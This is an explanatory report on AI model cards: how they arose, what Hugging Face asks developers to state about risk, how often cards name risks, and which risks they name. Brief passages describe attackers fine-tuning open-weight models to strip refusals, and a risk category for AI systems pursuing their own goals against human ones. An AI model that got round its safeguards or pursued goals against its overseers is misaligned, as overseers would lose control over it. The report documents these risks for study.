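# Model Cards and What They Show About Developers' Views of Risk

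## What is a model card, and what does it ask developers to say about risk?

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model to describe its intended uses, training, evaluation, limitations and risks. The model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to turn an input such as a photograph or a question into an output. People can learn almost nothing from looking at these numbers about what the model is good for or where it fails, so anyone deciding whether to use it has to test it or rely on what its makers have written.

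Hobbyists write model cards, and so do the largest AI companies. The cards range from a few lines to thirty pages. A card is one of the few public places where a developer puts a model's risks in writing. Whether it reliably shows what the developer thinks those risks are depends first on what developers are expected to include and how strict those expectations are.

### The original proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model card, a document of one or two pages that accompanies a model. Nearly all of the paper's nine authors worked at Google. They were concerned about errors that came to light only after systems were in use and the people affected had spoken up. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that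 such systems made disproportionate errors on groups such as darker-skinned women. A model card would state what the model was for and give test results separately for different groups of people, so that readers could see bad results for some groups even when the average was good.

Model cards draw on documentation from older industries. Makers of electronic components publish datasheets that give a part's performance under different test conditions, and warning labels on food and toys inspired the passage on uses to avoid. A parallel proposal for describing datasets drew on the nutrition label, and Mitchell and colleagues suggested attaching such a description to a card. Partnership on AI's *2.3 Research Themes on Documentation for Transparency* traces AI documentation templates in general to the same two sources, electronics data sheets and food labels.

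Comparing model cards to nutrition labels makes them sound somewhat more exact than they are. A nutrition label reports quantities that a laboratory can measure in an agreed way, but Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that machine learning had no standard stress tests and no standard format for reporting them. A statement of risk is even less like a nutrition label, because it is partly a prediction about what strangers will do with the model.

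The proposed card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Several of these cover risk. Developers list out-of-scope uses under intended use, and any remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the test data, under caveats. Mitchell and colleagues ask about risk most directly under ethical considerations, where developers describe what risks may arise when people use the model, who might be harmed, and how likely and how large the harm is. A developer who cannot work this out should note that the risks "were considered but remain unknown". If developers followed that instruction, a reader who found a gap could tell whether the developer had looked for risks and reached no answer or had never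 looked.

Mitchell and colleagues filled in two cards as examples. The first, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, warns against using the program to detect emotion, because the people who labelled the training pictures judged only physical appearance. It also notes that the tests did not cover race or skin type. The second, for a classifier that scores how toxic an online comment is, rules out fully automated moderation and judgments about specific individuals. These limits are specific and useful, but neither card answers the question about harms with an estimate of who might be harmed, how probably or how badly. Under ethical considerations, the smile card notes that the faces belong to celebrities, and the toxicity card lists the team's values and a decision about privacy.

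Mitchell and colleagues, who proposed model cards, acknowledged that the usefulness and accuracy of a card "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommended using outside audits and adversarial testing as well. *EvalCards* (2025) faults the format for having no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments, which have since become central to judging general-purpose models.

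### Hubs, open weights and derivative models

The format has since spread through hubs, public websites where anyone can upload and download models. The largest is Hugging Face, which *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes as the primary global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019. It had more than two million public models in 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026), and 2.96 million by August 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Other hubs have adopted the same kind of card, as OpenCSG's *Model Cards* shows.

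An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. People who download such a model often change it and upload the result, which is then a derivative model. There are four main kinds:

- A fine-tune is a model that someone has trained further, usually on a smaller set of data for a particular purpose.
- An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes how a model behaves while leaving the original parameters as they were.
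- A quantised copy stores the parameters less precisely, so that the model takes up less memory and runs on cheaper machines.
- A merge combines the parameters of two or more models into one.

Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's 2026 figures, reports 151,448 derivatives of a single model family, Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to The AI Wire, the Qwen team published only 54 of the 28,531 compressed copies of its models in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. So the person who uploads a model, and who would write its card, may have had no part in the original training and may know little about the model's risks beyond what the first developer wrote.

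### What Hugging Face asks for

On Hugging Face, a model card is a text file called README.md in the same folder as the model. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes a card as having two parts. The first, at the top, is a block of metadata in YAML, a simple format of labelled fields that software can read. These fields give the licence, the language, the training datasets, and the base model if the upload is a derivative. Visitors to the website can filter models by these fields. The second part is ordinary prose, and almost everything about risk belongs there. The nearest thing to a risk field in the metadata is a "not-for-all-audiences" tag, which puts a warning in front of the page.

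The prose in a model card can follow a template. Ezi Ozoani, Marissa Gerchick and Margaret Mitchell (the first author of the original proposal) released the current version in 2022 with Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook*, along with a tool for writing cards and a study of how people used them. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* explains how to fill it in. The template's core risk section consists of two headings.

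Under "Out-of-Scope Use", the developer should list foreseeable misuse and what users ought not to do. The instructions define misuse as using the model "in a way it will not work for", which is odd because it seems to leave out harmful uses for which the model works well, such as writing convincing fraudulent emails. Only the instruction to list what users ought not to do clearly covers such uses. A developer may also forbid them in an acceptable use policy, a list of prohibited uses that is separate from the licence or attached to it.

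The template's "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" section defines a bias as a stereotype, or a difference in performance that disadvantages some group; a risk as a problem for society that the model might cause; and a limitation as a likely way for the model to fail that the user can do something about. The developer then answers the question, "What are the known or foreseeable issues stemming from this model?" This is much less demanding than the 2018 wording, and one vague sentence would count as an answer. Developers are no longer asked for likelihood, magnitude and the people affected, or told to record risks that they considered but could not determine.

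Hugging Face also recommends who should write each part of the card. The developer, who writes the code and runs the training, is best placed to describe limitations. Bias and risks need a "sociotechnic", meaning someone who studies how technology and society affect each other, such as a lawyer, an ethicist or a rights advocate. A project organiser covers the model's basic details and its uses. One person may take several roles, and someone working alone has to take them all. Many uploaders will not have the kind of expert the guidance calls for in the risk section.

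The template marks many parts as optional, including downstream use, technical specifications, the glossary and the names of the card's authors. The two risk headings are not marked optional. The "Societal Impact Assessment" is, and it covers whether anyone has tested the model for violent content or non-consensual intimate imagery, and whether it is safe for children. Developers are therefore expected to describe risks, but not necessarily to report these tests.

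In practice the distinction matters little, because the whole card is optional. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* tells uploaders that cards "are not a requirement when publishing models" and that they may leave sections out, though it recommends filling in as many as possible. Its *Model(s) Release Checklist* lists limitations and biases last among six things a card should cover, and offers a button that fills the file with placeholders for the uploader to replace.

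Uploaders can publish a model without a model card. The page for aamodv's *test*, a small language model, shows "No model card" where the text would be, but the model's files are publicly available.

### An empty risk section and a filled one

Some uploaders leave the template unchanged, as with the card for *gemma pro 3.1b ko v0.1*, which software generated when the uploader sent the model to the hub. The "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" and "Out-of-Scope Use" sections contain only the placeholder "More Information Needed". The recommendations consist of a stock line that users "should be made aware of the risks, biases and limitations of the model", but the card names no risks. People had downloaded the model 3,554 times in the previous month.

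*Model Card for model-card-testing* has filled-in sections on out-of-scope use and risk. The first warns against using the model to intentionally create "hostile or alienating environments" and adds that the model was not trained to be factual. The second begins, "Significant research has explored bias and fairness issues with language models". These warnings are reasonable but general enough to fit almost any language model. The card seems to be a trial run, given its name and its related models, "fake_model1" and "fake_model2". Its text still counts as a substantive risk statement in the minimal sense that it names at least one risk, unlike a bare heading, a placeholder or a link. But it contains no sign that anyone examined this particular model, whereas the smile detector's warning about emotion could only have come from someone who knew how the labels were made.

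### System cards

Large AI companies often publish a longer document called a system card. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, describes system cards as technical reports on how companies develop, evaluate and deploy AI systems. The system is the model plus what the company puts around it, such as filters, monitoring and access rules.

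Anthropic's June 2026 system card shows why the difference matters. It covers a single model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to a small number of trusted partners. A description of the parameters alone would miss most of what makes their risks different.

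With open weights, the company has no such control. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) is called a model card, OpenAI says, because many other people will build the two models into their own systems and decide how to keep those systems safe. Once the weights are released, a determined attacker could retrain the models to stop refusing harmful requests, and OpenAI could neither add protections nor withdraw access. To test this risk, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model for harmful biological, chemical and cyber tasks, as an attacker might. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the resulting model still fell short of "High" capability, a threshold in OpenAI's own safety framework. The card names a threat, describes a test and reports a result that outsiders can dispute. It is more than thirty pages long and has much in common with a system card, so a document's title is a poor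 guide to how much a company has disclosed.

### Actual, believed and stated risk

A model card contains only stated risks, those the developer has put in writing. These can differ both from the model's actual risks, which are the harms it could cause whether or not anyone has noticed them, and from its believed risks, which are those the developer thinks it has.

The toxicity classifier illustrates the difference between a system's actual risks and what its developers believe about them. Its first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", which was a risk from the day of release to anyone whose comments it scored. Some users noticed the fault, and the example card by Mitchell and colleagues later documented it. Neither the fault nor the card establishes what the developers believed on the day of release.

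A model card's statements about risk can differ from what the developer believes or from the actual risk. Developers may not know about a risk; one respondent in a Hugging Face user study warned of biases "that the developer might not be aware of". They may know about a risk and not disclose it, or publish a conclusion without the evidence for it. Samadi (2026) observes in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that the evidence most critical to a decision can be missing from large companies' release documents and remain inside the company. A developer may also state a risk without believing in it or having any view on it, as when software inserts the standard recommendation. A sincere warning may also be wrong, because the model is too weak to do what the developer fears.

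A developer may also think a harm is possible but too unlikely to mention in the model card. Readers can't tell from the card whether the developer made that judgment or never considered the harm.

Whose view of risk a card expresses is also not always clear. The template has separate fields for who developed the model, who shared it and who wrote the card, and these may be three different parties. Independent developers accounted for 39% of downloads on the hub in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. Hugging Face says that individuals and small groups concentrated on compressing, adapting and redistributing other people's models. A hobbyist who compresses a model to run on a laptop may have no opinion about its risks beyond trusting whoever trained it.

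A company publishes a single model card, though the people within it may disagree about the risk. The gpt-oss card reports an internal committee's verdict on dangerous capabilities, and an appendix separates the recommendations that OpenAI implemented from those it did not adopt. "OpenAI believes the risk is low" is therefore shorthand for the outcome of a procedure, and some of the people who took part may have thought the risk was much higher.

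## How many uploaded models come with any statement about risk?

In mid-2024, about 2% of model cards on Hugging Face named a risk, and another 12% had a section for risks but named none. Two research teams independently arrived at figures of about 2%, but both counts are more than two years old, and the hub has roughly quadrupled in size since. Other researchers have published figures as high as 75% for what sounds like the same thing. Most of the difference comes from what they counted and which models they looked at.

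### Limitations sections in October 2022

Several later studies compare their results with a count in *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024). The paper found cards in 32,111 of the 74,970 model repositories on the hub on 1 October 2022. A repository is the folder that holds one model and its files. The paper gives the share as 44.2%, but its counts give 42.8%. The cards came from 6,392 accounts, fewer than a third of the 20,455 that had uploaded a model.

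The team then used keywords to detect which sections each card contained. A mention of CO2, for instance, marked a section on environmental impact. Training was by far the most common subject, with a section in 74.3% of cards. Only 17.4% had a section on limitations, 15.4% had one on evaluation and 2.0% had one on environmental impact. About 7.5% of all models, including those without a card, had a section on limitations.

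Cards for more popular models were more likely to include a limitations section. Among the 1,000 most downloaded models with cards, 22.1% had one, and among the top 100 the share was still only 39.0%. The share of cards with a limitations section was falling over time, while the share with a training section was rising.

The 17.4% figure is a generous measure of how many developers had written about risk, because it can include sections that no person wrote and limitations that are purely technical, such as a maximum input length of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). Of the 639 environmental sections, 542 matched text that automatic model-building tools insert.

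### What was in the risk sections of July 2024

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) repeated the count on a much larger hub and also examined what the sections contained. The numbers fell at each step.

| Stage, July 2024 | Number | Share of all cards |
|---|---|---|
| Model repositories | 765,973 | – |
| Repositories with a card | 461,181 | 100% |
| Cards with a risk section | 64,116 | 13.9% |
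| Cards that name at least one risk | 9,668 | 2.1% |
| Cards with distinct risk text | 2,672 | 0.6% |

To find the risk sections, Rao and colleagues searched the cards for terms such as risks, limitations, bias, ethical considerations, out-of-scope uses, misuse and safety. This produced the 14% figure that other writers often repeat. The figure counts headings, most of which had nothing useful under them. In 52,983 of the 64,116 cards, the uploader had left the default template unchanged. The card for *gemma pro 3.1b ko v0.1*, which contains "More Information Needed", would pass this search, as would a card with a page of careful warnings. Rao and colleagues at one point refer to "completed risk sections" when they give the 14%, although they found that 85% of those sections had no substantive information about risk.

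The remaining empty sections, at most 1,465, include some from cards that sent the reader to another card. Such a link can be useful, especially on a compressed copy of someone else's model, but there are too few to change the result much.

That leaves 9,668 cards that mention a risk, with 37,401 mentions in total, or just under four per card. The team used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to identify sections that discussed risks and extract the risks from them. Its output agreed with human readers 90% of the time on a sample of 50 cards. The count of 9,668 is therefore an estimate, though an error of that size would not turn 2% into 14%. Most of these cards share their wording with others, so only 2,672 distinct texts remain.

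### Did risk reporting get worse?

Rao and colleagues also applied their method to the October 2022 cards, which Liang's team had released, and concluded that the share with risk sections had since fallen from 17% to 14%. But their paper gives two different numbers for 2022. The methods and the accompanying table give 5,546 cards with risk sections, or 17.3% of the total, while the results give 4,546, or 14.2%, which would mean there was hardly any fall. The larger number is probably right, since it almost matches the 17.4% that Liang and colleagues found in the same cards, but the breakdown in the results adds up to the smaller one.

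The contents of risk sections changed far more than the share of cards that had one. According to the breakdown in the results, 4,179 of the 2022 cards had a risk section with some information about risk, and only 367 had one without any. Those 4,179 were about 13% of all cards, compared with 2.1% in 2024. The number of cards naming a risk more than doubled between those years, but the total number of cards grew fourteenfold. About nine in ten of the additional risk sections contained no information about risk.

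The most likely cause is the template. *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub* (Schölzel, 2024) dates the release of Hugging Face's updated templates and card-writing tool to December 2022, two months after the first snapshot. Software could now produce a card with every recommended heading and no content, and uploaders who would previously have published no card, or a card without a risk section, began to publish cards with an empty risk section.

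Many of the 2022 warnings were copies too. Only 322 cards that year (1.0%) had distinct risk text, compared with 0.6% in 2024. That decline is much too small to suggest that developers had become six times less willing to write about risk.

### A separate count in June 2024

In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues counted risk statements a month before Rao's team did, using a different method. They started with the 700,072 repositories on the hub on 15 June 2024, removed those with private files or history, and kept only the models that someone could use, which left 456,545.

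They then ran a scanner, built by Hugging Face's society and ethics team, that checks whether an uploader has filled in particular sections of a card. They surveyed the placeholder phrases that software libraries insert by default and screened them out. After this screening, 2.2% of the models had documentation of risks or limitations, 15.9% had evaluation results, and 0.7% had carbon emissions data. About one model in a thousand had all three.

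The 2.2% from Chakraborti's team is a share of usable models, with or without a card, whereas Rao's 2.1% is a share of cards. But 2.2% of 456,545 is about 10,000 models, close to the 9,668 that Rao and colleagues found. Two teams with different tools and different rules for excluding models found about the same number of risk statements on the hub in the same summer, which is the best reason to trust the result. Excluding private files may have lowered Chakraborti's figure a little, if developers who restrict access to a model are also more inclined to write about its dangers.

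Chakraborti and colleagues note that their rate is much lower than the one Liang's team reported, and they connect this with the removal of placeholder text. That explains the difference between 14% and 2% in 2024, but it cannot explain much of the difference from 2022, when few risk sections were empty. Most of that difference reflects a real change in what people were uploading.

### Counts made in 2026

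The newest figures for the whole hub cover only whether a model has a card. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) collected 3,030,698 models created up to 2 September 2026 and found a card for 66.4% of them. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) found 2,305,649 models on 22 December 2025, of which 753,881 had no card, so about 67% had one. The share with a card rose from 43% in 2022 to 60% in 2024 and has since levelled off at around two-thirds. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of models with no documentation at all at over 60% in one place and over 50% in another. The higher figure was roughly true in 2022 but not when the paper was published.

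Having a card means very little by this measure. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues note that they checked only for a README.md file, not for meaningful content. Bajcsy and Keyrouz found 14 such files, totalling more than 56 gigabytes, in which the uploader had put the model's parameters instead of documentation.

Bajcsy and Keyrouz also counted the words in nearly 1.6 million of these files, excluding common English words such as "the". The two most frequent were "information" and "needed", ahead of "model", and "optional" came fourth. "Information", "needed" and "optional" appear in the unfilled template, so their high rank suggests that placeholder text was still extremely common at the end of 2025. The ranking doesn't show how many cards are empty, because one unfilled template repeats the phrase "information needed" under many headings.

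*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) has the largest count from 2026 of what risk sections contain. The researchers started from 2.94 million models and kept only those with more than 100 downloads, which left 97,940. They then used an existing tool to generate a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into a piece of software, for each model from the information on its Hugging Face page. The tool found technical limitations for 16.7% of the 97,940 models and a safety-risk assessment for 9.8%.

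These percentages depend heavily on what the tool can recognise. It found no statement of intended use or ethical considerations for any of the 97,940 models. Intended use is a standard heading that many developers fill in, so the tool must be missing some of these statements. It may also count text with no useful content. It found a description for almost every model, but when Erfan and colleagues checked for placeholders, only 211 of the descriptions, or 0.22%, were meaningful. They report no such check for limitations or safety risks.

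None of these 2026 studies repeats the 2024 counts, which covered the whole hub and excluded placeholder text. The 2% figure therefore describes the hub in the summer of 2024, when it held about a quarter as many models as it does now. The share could have risen or fallen since.

### Why the figures range from 2% to 75%

The highest figure comes from *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which reports safety-specific fields for 75.2% of the 500 most downloaded models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 cards and found information on out-of-scope uses in about 60% of them, on bias and fairness in about 60%, and on safety evaluation in about 65%.

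| Count | Date of data | Models or cards covered | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | October 2022 | 32,111 cards | Limitations section | 17.4% |
| Schölzel | September 2023 | Cards of models with at least 3 likes | Heading on risk, bias, limitations, safety or ethics | 15–20% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | June 2024 | 456,545 usable models | Risk section, placeholders removed | 2.2% |
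| Rao and colleagues | July 2024 | 461,181 cards | Risk section, with or without content | 13.9% |
| Rao and colleagues | July 2024 | 461,181 cards | At least one named risk | 2.1% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 2025 | 100 cards | Any mention of out-of-scope use | about 60% |
| Chae and colleagues | January 2026 | 500 most downloaded models | Safety-specific fields | 75.2% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 2026 | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | Limitations found by a tool | 16.7% |

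The share depends heavily on the denominator. The 9,668 cards in Rao's count are 15% of all risk sections, 2.1% of all cards and 1.3% of all models. The share is higher among better-documented models. Among 7,092 models whose size and training data were public, Chakraborti's team found that 7.9% documented their risks, more than three times the rate for usable models in general.

Most models on Hugging Face are hardly used, but a platform-wide percentage counts each of them as much as a model with a hundred million downloads. In *Model Card Metadata Collection from Hugging Face to Foster Multidisciplinary AI Research*, Suryani, Karmakar and colleagues found that almost half of the models in their data from 2024 and 2025 had no downloads. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, collected 2,669,509 models in February 2026. Of these, 967,002 were at least six months old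 and at least 300 megabytes in size, and only 66,909 of those had at least two likes.

Counting every upload equally shows what uploaders typically write, but finding out what users typically see requires giving more weight to the models that people download more. None of these teams did that for risk statements. Liang's team did it for cards in general and found that the 43% of models with a card accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Users therefore encounter undocumented models much less often than the raw count implies, but the cards they see may not include any statement about risk.

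Small samples can also be unrepresentative. Over 90% of the 100 cards in the *AI Transparency Atlas* reported evaluation metrics, whereas Chakraborti's team found evaluation results for 15.9% of usable models. The 100 cards are evidently far better than average, so their 60% figure for out-of-scope use can't be applied to the whole hub.

The breadth of the search also affects the count. Chae and colleagues searched the whole card for keywords, including "ecosystem" and any word beginning with "capabilit" or "environment", so a card that advertises a model's "reasoning capabilities" matches even if it mentions no danger. Searching only the headings avoids this problem but counts templates that were never filled in. Such templates may also have inflated the result of an earlier study of 159,000 models, in which 18% reported information on bias, according to *When Models Meet Users* (2026).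 That figure is much closer to the counts of headings than to the counts of content.

Heading searches can also miss risk statements because developers name sections differently. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the documents they examined. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and the licence under eight. A count like Rao's may miss a warning that appears under an unusual heading or in an opening paragraph with no heading. A search for English terms will also tend to miss cards in other languages.

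Nobody has measured how many statements the 2024 searches missed, but only a very large error would change the overall finding. If 10% of cards actually named a risk, Rao's team must have missed nearly four in five of those cards.

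## Which risks do developers name, and how specifically?

About four in five of the risks that developers name in model cards concern biased output, offensive output or poor performance. Misuse accounts for about 4%, and AI systems pursuing their own goals for less than 1%. In a study of popular models, three-quarters of the documents that discussed risky behaviour mentioned it only briefly, with no example or test result.

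### How the risk catalogue works

The percentages come from the AI Model Risk Catalog, which Rao and colleagues built from the small fraction of cards with distinct risk text. They had GPT-4o rewrite each risk it found as a verb and an object, with a reason where necessary, in at most 20 words. Their instructions gave "Underperforms on non-English languages" as one example. This produced 3,588 different phrases. Two of the researchers then removed overlapping phrases by hand, keeping the fuller version of each, which left 2,863 risks.

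The shared format makes the statements comparable but removes the developers' hedging. Because the instructions exclude the word "potentially", a warning that a model might discriminate and a report that it does can end up as the same entry. The catalogue therefore records which risks developers named, but hardly anything about how likely they thought those risks were.

GPT-4o then sorted the risks into the seven categories of the MIT taxonomy, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) drew up from dozens of earlier frameworks in *The AI Risk Repository*. It sorted each risk three times, and Rao's team kept a category only if it came up at least twice. On a sample of 50 risks, GPT-4o's categories matched those of human readers 84% of the time, slightly below its 90% agreement when extracting the risks. Many of the disagreements were over borderline cases, such as a fake news story, which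 could count as misinformation or misuse. The team also reviewed the whole catalogue by hand and found under 1% of the risks, fewer than about 29, in the wrong category. Errors of that size do not affect the main pattern, though they matter more for the smallest categories.

The choice of taxonomy matters more. Rao and colleagues also tried one from Google DeepMind, which has no category for a model that works badly. Many technical faults therefore fit none of its categories, and the category for representation and toxicity grew to over 62%. Someone who saw only that version would think developers wrote mostly about prejudice and offensive language.

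### Developers, researchers and recorded incidents

Rao and colleagues compared the risks developers named with two other collections. One was the repository behind the MIT taxonomy, which then held 967 risks that researchers had named in 43 frameworks. (It has since grown to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.) The other was the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, which held 869 incidents in January 2025.

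| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | about 40%, with the next row | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | (included above) | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

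The largest category of risk that developers name accounts for 44% of all risks. It consists of unfair discrimination (24%), exposure to toxic content (12%) and unequal performance across groups (8%). The paper elsewhere gives 8% for toxic content, but the three shares add up to 44% only if that figure is 12%.

The second category's full name, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", makes it sound more serious than it is. Lack of capability or robustness accounts for 35 of its 37 percentage points. Developers find such faults, like trouble with "texts longer than 128 tokens", in ordinary testing. They hardly mention effects on society, such as inequality and the concentration of power, which researchers write about much more. This is understandable, since no test of a single model would reveal those effects.

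It is unclear whether the comparison counts a warning that appears on a thousand cards once or a thousand times. Rao and colleagues write that they counted every mention, including duplicates, but the developers' percentages match the ones they give for the catalogue of distinct risks.

### What changed between 2022 and 2024

Rao and colleagues built a second catalogue from the October 2022 cards, with 474 distinct risks. System failures were the most common category that year, followed by discrimination, and by 2024 the order had reversed. Misinformation's share fell to a third of its earlier level, while the share for malicious use rose fourfold and the share for privacy and security rose sixfold.

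The increases in malicious use and in privacy and security look large because both started from very few statements. If malicious use made up 4% of the risks in 2024 after a fourfold rise, it made up about 1% in 2022, or roughly five statements. The sixfold rise in privacy and security started from two or three statements. The number of distinct misinformation risks roughly doubled, even though their share fell from about 30% to 10%, because the catalogue grew sixfold.

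Rao and colleagues plausibly link the growth in misuse and privacy risks to the spread of models that handle images and other media. The average length of the distinct risk sections also fell, from 883 characters to 760.

### Do developers have a blind spot for misuse?

Malicious use makes up 22% of the incidents but only 4% of the risks developers name. Rao and colleagues call this a "clear blind spot", but much of the gap would exist even if developers had overlooked nothing. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of incidents. In one case, deepfake videos helped scammers take thousands of dollars from Canadian immigrants.

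Incident counts depend on what journalists cover and what volunteers then submit. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the reports in the database are almost all in English and favour surprising or controversial events. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. It may never enter a database, because no journalist reports it and no victim can afford to pursue it, whereas a shocking answer from an American chatbot goes viral and is likely to be recorded. Slow harms are also missing, according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), because databases define an incident as a single event. A deepfake scam has a date, a victim and a video, so it is much easier to record than gradual discrimination.

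The incident figures also change quickly. A later count on the database's site classifies 283 of 988 incidents (29%) as malicious use. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies incidents from the same database, has since reported 35% overall and 57% for incidents from 2025. Comparing the same 2024 cards with these newer figures would make the blind spot look far larger.

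The two collections also cover different kinds of AI. Language models make up 62% of the hub, whereas about half of reported incidents involve systems for generating video, voice or images, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Someone who uploads a model for sorting film reviews has no reason to warn about deepfakes. Developers seem to write about misuse more often when it is a realistic possibility. Models that accept several kinds of input account for about 2% of the catalogue but 14% of its misuse risks. Many incidents, such as one in which a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers, have nothing to do with downloadable models.

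Counting risks instead of documents also makes misuse look rarer. If a card has one sentence about misuse and nine about accuracy, misuse makes up only 10% of the risks counted, even though the developer clearly considered it. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (Gao, Zahedi et al., 2024) counted documents and found that 21% of its sample warned about malicious use. The sample consisted mostly of documents for popular models that already discussed ethics, so the figure is weak evidence about the hub as a whole. It does show that many developers who write about risk consider misuse.

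However, the misuses they have in mind differ from those most common in the incident database. Of the misuse warnings that Gao and colleagues found, 63% were about harmful or offensive content, 18% about disinformation and propaganda, and 11% about violations of privacy. Fraud was not among the common types. This supports fairly well a narrower version of the blind spot, in which developers who warn about misuse tend to think of abuse and propaganda but seldom of scams. It is impossible to tell whether the other 98% of uploaders have the same gap, since their cards name no risks.

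A fairer test would compare cards for image, voice and video generators with incidents involving such generators. It might find that the cards name capabilities without naming the harms they enable. For example, one entry in the catalogue, from the card for a text-to-video model, lists the risk "outputs realistic faces". This is a capability scammers need, but the entry doesn't mention scams or victims.

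Companies' legal filings have a similar bias towards technical failures. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved disclosed to US investors. In half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before or after the incident. The filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to public information or democratic processes. The study matched each incident to the company that provided or deployed the system, so the difference between language models and deepfake generators cannot explain this gap. Companies only have to disclose what matters to investors, a narrower duty than describing a model's risks. Still, the result makes it less likely that the technical emphasis in model cards comes only from hobbyists who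 lack expertise.

### Loss of control and dangerous capabilities

The MIT taxonomy has a subcategory for AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human ones, which is roughly what people mean by loss of control. It makes up less than 1% of the risks developers name, or fewer than 30 of 2,863. Another subcategory covers dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception, weapons development or hacking. It cannot account for more than about 2% of the risks, because everything in the system-failure category other than poor performance adds up to about that much. Some developers may have described weapons or cyberattacks as misuse, but all misuse together makes up only 4%.

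These risks are just as rare among incidents. In the AI Incident Database's count, poor performance accounts for 253 of the 261 system failures, and the other eight are spread across all other subcategories, including loss of control. Fraud and disinformation account for all but six of the 283 incidents of malicious use. This is weak evidence that developers are right to leave such risks out, because a record of past harm cannot rule out a new kind of disaster, and people who worry about loss of control mostly worry about future systems.

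Most model cards on the hub can reasonably leave out loss of control. A small classifier that labels emotions in text, for example, doesn't pose that risk. The risk is relevant to the few models with advanced capabilities, and a percentage taken across all cards is almost no help in judging how their cards treat it. The catalogue also ends in July 2024, so it leaves out later releases such as gpt-oss, which OpenAI tested for dangerous capabilities.

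### How much detail developers give

Gao and colleagues studied how thoroughly developers write about ethics. They collected 2,347 documents from GitHub, a site for sharing software, and from the 2,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in December 2023. They searched these for ethical terms, removed irrelevant results by hand, and kept one document from each group with nearly identical wording. This left 265 documents, 186 of them from Hugging Face. One researcher analysed most of them, and the others checked the results.

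The findings fell into six themes. Risky model behaviour, such as biased output, and limits on how people should use the model each appeared in 49% of the documents. Ways of reducing risk appeared in 43%, references to other material in 32%, and problems with the training data in 28%. A mixed group, in 39%, included disclaimers, carbon emissions and sections developers left blank.

Most of the discussion was shallow. Among documents that described risky behaviour, 75.3% only mentioned it, 18.5% gave an example and 6.2% reported a test result. Bias was the most common subject, but 38% of the mentions of bias did not specify what kind. Gender came up in 22% and race in 10%.

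Advice on what to do about the risks was often too general to use. About 28% of the documents advised developers who might build on the model, and only 35% of those suggested anything concrete. The card for StableBeluga-13B, a language model from Stability AI, tells developers to "perform safety testing and tuning tailored to their specific applications". This is sensible, but developers who know how to do it would probably do it without being told. The card for Salesforce's CTRL, another language model, is more useful because it recommends screening the model's inputs and outputs, and proposes a check in the interface to block certain inputs.

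Gao and colleagues acknowledge that judging the level of detail is subjective. But their sample leans towards popular models and excludes copies, so the typical card on the hub is almost certainly vaguer than the ones they studied.

### Three statements, from vague to specific

A vague warning and a specific one both count as substantive risk statements, but the specific one is much more useful to a reader. According to *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a full description of a risk should explain who might be harmed and how, give evidence or a realistic scenario, specify the conditions under which the harm occurs, and include examples of harmful output. A quicker test for vagueness is whether the warning would still be true on another model's card.

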